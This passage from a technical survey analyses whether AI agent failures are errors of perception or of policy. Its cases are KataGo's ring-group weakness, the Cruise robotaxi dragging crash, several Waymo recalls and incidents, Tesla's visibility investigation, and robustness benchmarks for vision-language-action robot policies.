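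Wu was more than 70% confident that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups because it counts the same liberties twice. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, so it could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can go round again. A group with five liberties might then appear to have ten and look safe. Large, vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games, so ordinary training would do little to correct the error.

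If Wu is right, the failure resembles a perception error. The number of liberties is a fact about the present board, just as a cyclist's position is a fact about the road, and KataGo would choose better moves if it had the number right. But KataGo may instead count the liberties correctly and misjudge whether the group will survive, which would be an evaluation error. The gift attack is closer to an evaluation error, since the network has the position and the rule but gives the rule no weight.

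The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The transformer's defeat counts against blaming only the passing of totals between neighbours, but not against blaming a shortage of examples. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing the two designs defended better than a purely convolutional one, so the design does seem to matter. A sceptic in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* objected that nobody had reverse-engineered the networks and that accounts of what they had learned were guesswork. That is a fair criticism of the liberty-counting theory, but it doesn't affect the result of breaking the ring.

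Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. An experimenter could check whether these channels hold a liberty count and, if they do, correct the count and see whether KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning becomes accurate.

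*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) shows why such a test needs care. It used chosen sequences of moves to make chess models predict illegal ones, then used a probe to read each model's apparent board position. The illegal move would have been legal on that board in 2% to 58% of cases, depending on the model's training. Those cases look like perception errors, but the probe and the part of the model that chose the moves responded to almost unrelated changes in the input, so the probe's board may not have guided the move.

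Search is a less likely source of the original fault in KataGo. It relies on the network to select which continuations to explore, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search will put little computation into ways to capture it. More search reduces the losses, but an amateur can avoid the trap with far less calculation. Until someone shows that KataGo miscounts, "failure of evaluation" is the safer label. Under either label, the repair is better training or a different network, because KataGo already has perfect information about the board.

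### Rare failures and deliberate ones

Critics can reasonably object that worst-case attacks are weak evidence of how often an agent fails in ordinary use. In the simulated robot tests, for example, random noise reduced the hopper's reward by 8%, but an attack of the same maximum size reduced it by 77%. KataGo played for years before anyone exploited its weakness with rings, and a driver may never pass a billboard with a stop sign hidden in an advertisement.

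A failure can become more common once people know how to cause it. Rings of stones were rare in Go until players learned that they beat the best programs. Some attacks also reveal misleading cues that occur by accident. For example, a standard detector reported the people pictured in ordinary advertisements as real pedestrians. A car that braked for such a picture would add to the phantom braking that drivers already report.

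A rare trigger also matters more as a fleet grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a misleading picture once every 10 million kilometres and brakes hard half the time. A fleet that drives 1 billion kilometres a year would meet 100 such pictures and brake hard for 50 of them. An attack experiment can measure how often a car brakes when it meets such a picture, but finding out how often the pictures appear requires records of ordinary driving.

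## Hidden pedestrians and misread scenes in driverless fleets, 2023 to 2026

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman with a Nissan, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody inside. It hit the woman, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

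Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two documents. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Taxi's speed |
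|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk ahead, against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
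| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The taxi detected, labelled and tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman still objects to the acceleration, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk and a slower car would have had more time to respond when the collision put her back in its path. If Koopman is right, accelerating was an error in the taxi's driving policy.

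The software's next mistake was in prediction. By 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane.

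### Half a second

After the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's software tracked her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The missing label did little harm at this point, because Cruise had programmed the taxi to treat an unidentified object in its path as a possible person. The taxi braked for "occupied space", but too late to slow by more than 0.5 mph.

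Exponent calculated that a brake command sent 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented the car from hitting her. The software sent the command about half a second later. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the car needed to brake. Cruise made a stronger claim when it released the findings, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

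Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported. People typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and the car then needed more than a second of braking. Koopman objects that the industry advertises faster reactions than a human's, so a human's reaction time is a strange excuse for a slow computer. However, some of the half-second delay may have helped the car avoid needless stops. Uber made the same trade-off when it held back braking in Tempe.

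### Why the taxi drove on

The dragging had different causes. When the taxi's software registered a collision, it used its last tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

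Cruise's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact they required the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. The taxi set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

Ground-truth substitution helps to separate these faults. The table applies it on paper, using the rules that Exponent describes.

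| Correct only this | Would the taxi have driven on? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The label "pedestrian" | Yes | The software responded to a collision with any non-vehicle as if it were a person |
| Her position at impact | No | A frontal impact led to an emergency stop |
| The lane edge on the map | Probably not | The taxi was already in an acceptable place |
| The rule for side impacts | No, if the new rule kept the car still until a person had checked | The wrong position would no longer have set the car moving |

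By this test the dragging was a perception error, and either of two corrections to the car's estimate would probably have prevented it. But the rule was also a policy error, which the wrong position estimate exposed. Even after a real side impact, the person hit may be lying next to the car's wheels. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would not have continued without finding out what had happened.

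The woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a wide-angle camera on the left side of the car from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. This was a missed detection for the car as a whole, even though she was occluded from the lidar. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that the training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. Recognising the legs would have prevented the dragging without an extra sensor under the car.

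Memory could also have prevented it. The software had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, lost her within a few metres of the car and then registered a collision. That sequence made it very likely that a person was under the car, whatever the sensors reported at that moment, but the software did not infer this. When her body made a front wheel spin, the software registered a loss of traction and later a fault in the car, and slowed the car to a stop for that reason. Otherwise the car might have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet.

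Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman's simplest remedy is to make the car wait for them after any crash that may have injured someone.

The public learned about the dragging late. Cruise left it out of its first two crash reports to NHTSA, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It took a later investigation to tell the faults apart, and few driverless crashes get such an investigation.

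### Poles, gates and chains

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has issued several recalls of its software. A recall usually means that Waymo has already updated its cars and is reporting the fault to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo has tended to leave the cause of the defect blank on the official form or mark it "not reported", so any diagnosis depends on the company's description of the defect.

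The clearest description concerns a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. A Waymo car with no passengers hit it on 21 May 2024 while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, such a collision could happen only if four things were true at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
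- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The car had evidently registered an object, since it had given it a score, but the score underestimated how much harm a collision would do. A driving system needs such an estimate, or it would brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a pole. This counts as a perception error, although nothing went undetected, because the score came from the perception system and a higher one would have made the car avoid the pole. Correcting the map would also have prevented the crash, and Waymo changed both the software and the map.

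Another recall, a year later, is much harder to diagnose. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates and chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more that took place up to December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection", so it does not separate perception errors from policy errors.

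Waymo has not disclosed what caused the 16 collisions, and the cause may differ between them. A car that hit a chain across a driveway may have missed it because it was thin, or may have detected it and scored it as harmless, as happened with the pole. Waymo says that new software, which reached its whole fleet of 1,212 cars by 26 December 2024, made such collisions much less likely.

### A child between waiting cars

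On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo car, went round its front, and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

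Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. If that is accurate, there was no missed detection, because she had been hidden, and the only possible error was the car's speed before she appeared.

Waymo also estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its statement as reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026). The comparison is useful for judging the car's reactions, but it doesn't show whether an attentive driver would have chosen that speed beside a queue of cars outside a school.

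If the car had been going slightly slower, it could have stopped before reaching the girl. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A car that began braking at the same point would therefore have stopped in time from any speed below about 15.9 mph, the square root of 253. This assumes that the girl came into view at the same distance from the car, and it relies on Waymo's rounded speeds.

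The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. It may have been, but the car had recently turned out of a junction with a stop sign, and gaining 2 mph after leaving the zone would have taken about a second of ordinary acceleration. The car's speed log would show whether it was speeding.

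NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. These were all clues that a child might be out of sight, and the investigation is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given them. The evidence so far shows that the child was occluded. If the car did not respond to the clues, it also misjudged the risk, which would be a policy error.

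### Planning for someone out of sight

A planner can prepare for hidden people by assuming that one is there. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Work out which parts of the scene the sensors cannot reach, and find the places where a hidden area borders the car's route, such as the front corner of a parked van.
2. Put an imaginary road user at each of those places, with the highest speed that is plausible for a child, a cyclist or a car.
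3. Calculate everywhere that road user could be at each future moment.
4. Choose a speed and path that would let the car stop, or get past, even if the road user turned out to be real.

To see what this demands, suppose a car passes a parked van at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, leaving a gap of 1 metre. A child could run out at 3 metres per second. The car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

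7.6 × 0.2 + 7.6² / (2 × 7) = 1.5 + 4.1 = 5.6 metres.

The child needs a third of a second to cross the gap, and the car covers 2.5 metres in that time. If the car is less than 2.5 metres away when the child appears, the front of the car gets past first. If the car is more than 5.6 metres away, it can stop in time. Between 2.5 and 5.6 metres, it can neither get past first nor stop in time.

Slowing down shrinks this danger zone. If v is the car's speed, a its braking, τ its reaction time, c the gap and u the child's speed, the zone disappears when

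v ≤ 2a × (c / u − τ)

The limit is 1.9 metres per second (about 4 mph) with a gap of 1 metre, and 6.5 metres per second (nearly 15 mph) with a gap of 2 metres. Moving one metre further from the parked vehicles more than triples the speed at which the car can pass them safely. Even at these speeds, a child could run into the side of the car.

A planner that always assumed a child was hidden behind a parked car would crawl down every street lined with parked cars, and other drivers would start overtaking it. Designers can instead estimate the probability that a child is there and weigh the harm of a collision against the delay, as with the braking penalties at the start of this report. The probability should be far higher outside a school at drop-off time than on the same street at midnight. It should rise when a car door has just opened or a sensor detects feet beneath a car. It should start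 close to certainty if the driverless car has already tracked the person, as in San Francisco.

### Stopping for school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, usually even if they are coming the other way. The rule makes sense because the bus may hide a child who is about to step out.

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began to break the rule against passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October in response to media reports. In a letter, the Austin school district listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, later wrote to Waymo about the district's letter.

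Waymo's cars had usually detected the school bus. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (Waymo, 2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off again too soon. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on to clear the way.

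The software made a policy error by ranking getting out of the bus's way above staying put. The incident also resembles a perception error, because a correct prediction would have kept the car where it was. But driving past the flashing lights would have been wrong even if the car really had been in the bus's way. Waymo updated the software so that it no longer gives moving out of the way priority over waiting for the bus.

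Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and pointed out that the cars' sensors were still fully able to detect people as the cars drove past. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rule exists largely to protect children who are still hidden from the passing car's sensors.

Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025, but incidents continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

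In this case, the car had correctly stopped and asked the right question. The immediate error was the assistant's, although the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. A wrong answer from a person affects the car in the same way as a missed detection, because both give it false information about the scene. Waymo could guard against this by keeping the car still whenever the answer contradicts its camera data. But if the car overrode its assistants, much of the benefit of having them would be lost.

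On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The query will assess the remedy and look into why the later incidents happened. Their causes have not been disclosed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

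The update may have sharply reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before the update was completed, so the period after the update may have been several times longer. Some of the later incidents may also have had nothing to do with the fault that Waymo repaired, as the Austin case suggests. NHTSA would need to publish the dates of the incidents and the distance driven near school buses before anyone could tell how well the update worked.

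Two more recalls followed in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that was possibly too deep to cross and slow down without stopping. As described, this is a policy error, because the car detected the water but did too little about it. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging a recall of 3,871 vehicles, describes the behaviour without giving its cause. A car might enter a construction zone because it missed the cones, or because it detected them but misunderstood which lane they closed.

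### Glare, fog and the argument over cameras

Unlike a parked van, low sun, fog and dust can degrade the whole image at once, and an agent that doesn't detect the loss may treat a washed-out image as an empty road. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, software that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The investigation followed four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, and covered about 2.4 million cars. The agency wanted to know whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

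That question involves both perception and policy. A car may fail to detect that its cameras are dazzled, or it may detect the problem but not slow down. In fog, as near a parked van, a car should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can observe.

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because their readings can conflict with those from the cameras, and the software then has to choose between them. Supporters of the camera-only approach add that people drive using their eyes, and that cameras are cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which then supply video for training.

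Defenders of lidar and radar reply that different sensors fail in different conditions. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly, so darkness and low contrast affect it much less. Radar works through fog and dust that would blind a camera. On this view, disagreement between sensors is useful because it indicates that at least one of them is wrong and that the car should slow down.

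The second argument is stronger on what a car can detect in glare or fog. But Musk is right that the benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors, as with the Williston car's rule that camera and radar had to agree. Lidar does not necessarily solve the problem either, since in the San Francisco crash it lost track of the woman at close range.

Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's records cannot show how much lidar and radar help, because the two companies' cars operate under different conditions. Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel in areas it has mapped in detail, whereas Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving on a much wider range of roads and are supposed to correct its mistakes. A fair test would feed recordings from the same drives to one planner, with and without the lidar and radar data, and compare its decisions in fog, glare and darkness.

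### How often people get hurt

Single incidents are weak evidence of how dangerous a fleet is, and most of the available crash rates come from the companies. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Waymo's researchers had published a similar figure earlier in 2025, a 92% reduction per mile over 56.7 million miles without a human driver.

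A gap that large is unlikely to be a counting artifact, although Waymo produced both figures and the comparison depends on how well the human drivers' roads match its own. The gap is good evidence that the cars detect and avoid most pedestrians better than people do. It is also compatible with every fault described above, because a fleet with a low overall rate can still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation.

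Injury rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. None of the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall filing would add to its crash rate. The Santa Monica collision counts as one injury crash whether the car was driving sensibly or too fast for the surroundings. Tesla's own figures are harder still to interpret because human drivers supervise the software and may prevent many of the crashes it would have caused.

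Pedestrian deaths are too rare to show much about the safety of a fleet this size. NHTSA counted about 7,300 in the United States in 2023, when Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or one death per 440 million miles. A fleet that had killed no pedestrians would have to drive about three times as far, or 1.3 billion miles, before statisticians could say with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the national rate.

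## Robot policies trained end to end and the scene changes that break them, 2023 to 2026

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man in his forties and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check the machine. The first reports blamed the robot's perception. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the sensor had recognised him as a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of produce it was handling.

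Two days after the accident, the police gave a different account, saying that early evidence pointed to human error, Kim reported for the Associated Press in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. An official denied that the robot had mistaken a person for a box, and said that security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carries the same statements, so it isn't independent confirmation.

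The later account is more convincing because it refers to video, but it comes from an unnamed official who spoke while police were still checking the machine for defects. No final official finding seems to be public. If the account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the machine had no way to detect the person holding it. A barrier that cut the power when he came within reach might have saved him, whereas a better box detector would not have. Western Australian regulator WorkSafe's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a similar death at a fertiliser factory, where a worker accidentally activated a light sensor and the arm trapped him.

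The head of the Goseong investigation also said that the robot simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets, and was not an advanced machine with artificial intelligence. The accident is therefore poor evidence about robots that learn to act from camera images. Evidence about those robots comes mostly from simulators and laboratories.

### From images to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that turns images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Most work roughly as follows:

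1. A fixed camera supplies a picture of the table, and often a camera on the robot's wrist supplies a close-up. Many models also receive the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A network that has already learned from images and text combines the pictures with the instruction.
3. An action module produces a short series of movements, called a chunk. In π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, this module generates the whole chunk as continuous motion. Some older models choose movements one at a time from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses words.
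4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

World-action models are close relatives that also learn to predict what the cameras will show next.

VLAs learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they are vulnerable to the same causal confusion as the driving network that used its own brake light to decide when to brake. Because they are end-to-end agents, they also produce no log of detected objects. If the robot closes its hand on empty air, its records don't show whether the network detected a bottle there.

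### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers test robot policies by changing one feature of the scene and measuring how often the robot still succeeds at the same task. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they trained on, with barely visible differences in where the objects start. A model can therefore score above 90% by memorising the tasks.

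*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors and tested ten models. The final benchmark has 10,030 variants of the original tasks. Under the official protocol (described in *DIVA*, 2026), a model trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each variant once. The table gives results from the initial study, with average losses calculated from its figures for all ten models.

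| What changed | Average loss, ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT success | π0 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Position or angle of the fixed camera | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise or blur | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra objects, or target moved | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
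| Background textures | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some were large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far from the scene. The ranking of the factors partly reflects how much the researchers varied each one.

Changing the camera position, lighting, noise or background leaves the robot and the objects where they were, so the correct movements stay the same. A failure that appears only after such a change is therefore a perception error, as it is when an attack alters an agent's observation. A new starting pose or a moved target requires different movements, so the robot may fail because it misjudges where things are, or because it registers them correctly but lacks a suitable movement.

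A wrist camera makes some models seem more robust to a moved camera than they are, because the test moves only the fixed camera and a policy can fall back on the wrist view. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of the camera tests with its wrist camera, but a version without one succeeded in only 16.8%. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blocks the wrist view so that policies can't rely on it.

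Newer models score higher overall, but some still do poorly when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its model and about 86% for π0.5. Its model reached only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than 2 points to lighting, background or noise, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

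Perception errors can also come from sensors other than cameras. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, in 93,800 trials including undisturbed ones. Occlusion in the camera image was the most harmful, reducing the models' success to an average of 32.7% of its normal level. Errors in the robot's reading of its own hand position were second, reducing it to 39.1%. Adding an irrelevant object was the least harmful, reducing it to 78.0%.

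### Reaching for an object that is gone

Zhou and colleagues told a model to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters hardly changed the robot's movements.

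Moving the target object had a similar effect. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual position. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

Zhou and colleagues call these failures perceptual hallucinations, but they also say that the models have memorised their movements, which is a different diagnosis. If the network registered a bottle on the empty table, the robot's reach was a perception error caused by a phantom detection. If the robot was replaying a trajectory from training, the reach was a policy error, because it would have reached for the same spot even with a correct estimate of the scene. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up, describes the same behaviour and warns that it does not by itself establish memorisation.

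*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) provides better evidence by covering or changing particular parts of the scene. The table shows average success rates for three of its six models. LingBot-VA is a world-action model.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Target partly or fully covered in the image | 91.3% | 93.4% | 84.7% |
| Gripper or points of contact covered in the image | 16.2% | 47.5% | 70.4% |
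| Extra object of the same category as the target | 80.0% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 4.3% | 22.3% | 8.0% |
| Container open instead of closed, or the reverse | 58.6% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| Container unchanged, but hard to tell if it is open | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.3% |

The models coped well when they could not see the target properly, but almost always failed when another object stood in its usual place. This suggests that they find the target largely by its usual position. The target had also moved in that test, which is hard for these models anyway. But the robots touched only the wrong object much more often in this test than when the extra object merely shared the target's colour or shape.

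The last two rows fit the same explanation. A robot must open a closed drawer before putting something in it, so a policy that ignored whether the drawer was open would fail when the drawer was closed. A confusing picture of the drawer would not affect that policy.

The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. In a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in all ten ordinary trials, but in only one of ten when another object replaced the target. In a simpler task of moving an object, its successes fell from ten to none.

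### More than a recording

The robots are not playing back a fixed recording, however. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* measured how much a robot gains from fresh images by comparing ordinary runs with runs in which the image freezes partway through. If S is the success rate, the comparison is

G = (S with disturbance, live − S with disturbance, frozen) − (S without disturbance, live − S without disturbance, frozen)

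When the experimenters moved the target during a run, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones, a gain of 5.4 percentage points. G, the gain in these runs minus the gain in undisturbed runs, was −46.1, so the gain in undisturbed runs must have been 51.5 points. The policy therefore made heavy use of live images when the target stayed still, but they rarely helped it follow a target that had moved.

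A plausible explanation is that the policy heads for a familiar place and uses the images to guide its hand there. Reaching for that place after the object has gone would then be a policy error, and a sharper camera would not fix it. But an end-to-end network may also have learned to treat the familiar place as evidence that the object is there, which would make the failure a perception error. A direct test would be to find the network's estimate of the target's position, if it has one, and check whether that estimate follows the object when it moves. If it does and the hand still goes to the old place, the failure is a policy error.

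*ReViP* (2026) tests a related failure called false completion, in which the robot behaves as if it has finished although something has gone wrong. In one test, blocks of cheese and butter swap places after the robot has started moving. A robot that continues towards its target's original position will pick up the wrong block.

### The wrong sauce

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked inside two VLAs to find out why the models ignore a change of instruction. They first kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, π0.5 went for the object from the original instruction in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, went for the original object in 96.5% and the requested one in 1.3%. Results on real robots were similar.

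Neither model ignored language entirely. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO's "Object" tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on its "Goal" tasks. The larger drop on the Goal tasks makes sense because they share one scene, so a robot needs the instruction to know what to do. In the Object tasks, the scene is usually enough to identify the task. Fei and colleagues had found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with no instruction, and concluded that it ignored language. That conclusion is too broad if it rests on scenes in which the instruction is unnecessary.

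Jiang and colleagues then trained probes to identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity, and the probes did so almost perfectly. But the probes used the part of the activity that corresponds to the instruction, where the object's name enters the network. Their success shows that the networks retained the name, not that they had found the object in the picture.

An attribution method based on attention, the weights that the network gives to parts of its input, provided a more useful clue. When the researchers changed the instruction from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. This was a perception error if the network mistook the tomato sauce for the BBQ sauce, but a policy error if it distinguished the two bottles and still went for the usual one. A single attention map can't show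 which error occurred, for the same reason that a saliency map couldn't show whether a Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy.

The researchers also broke the activity down into shared patterns, using a method related to the factorization in the CoinRun study. Before π0.5 and GR00T were trained on the robot tasks, the patterns mainly reflected which object the instruction named, but after training they mainly reflected which scene the robot was in. This change fits the robots' behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues say it does not establish the cause. An experimenter could test for a causal link by strengthening the "BBQ sauce" signal inside the network and checking whether the hand changes course.

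### Editing the picture before the robot acts

Some methods use attribution to prevent failures instead of explaining them. In 2024, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar introduced BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA", which edits each picture before the VLA receives it and requires no retraining of the VLA. A vision-language model first picks out the regions irrelevant to the instruction. The program then alters each region slightly and measures how much the VLA's planned movements change. If they change a lot, it paints out the object or recolours the background.

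This is a sensible use of perturbation saliency, because the method only has to identify regions that influence the robot and shouldn't, without explaining why they matter. But it addresses distractors and backgrounds, which were among the milder problems in the tests above, and does nothing about a moved camera. It also wouldn't help much when another object stands in the target's usual place, because painting that object out would leave an empty spot, and Zhou and colleagues' robot reached for an empty spot too.

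Editing can also create perception errors. If the vision-language model misclassifies a person's hand as irrelevant, the program could remove it from the image, and the VLA would be unable to avoid it. A robot that works near people would need a separate safeguard that uses the unedited images.

### When the arm blocks the view

When a robot reaches for its target, its arm often blocks the fixed camera's view. The wrist camera partly remedies this occlusion because it moves with the hand. None of *LIBERO-VPro*'s 12 test categories isolates occlusion by the arm, but several come close.

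In the simulated tests, corrupting the whole image did less harm during the grasp than while the robot was reaching for the object or carrying it. That is encouraging, since the arm is most likely to block the view around the time of the grasp. Demonstrations also contain this kind of occlusion, so a policy can learn to work with it.

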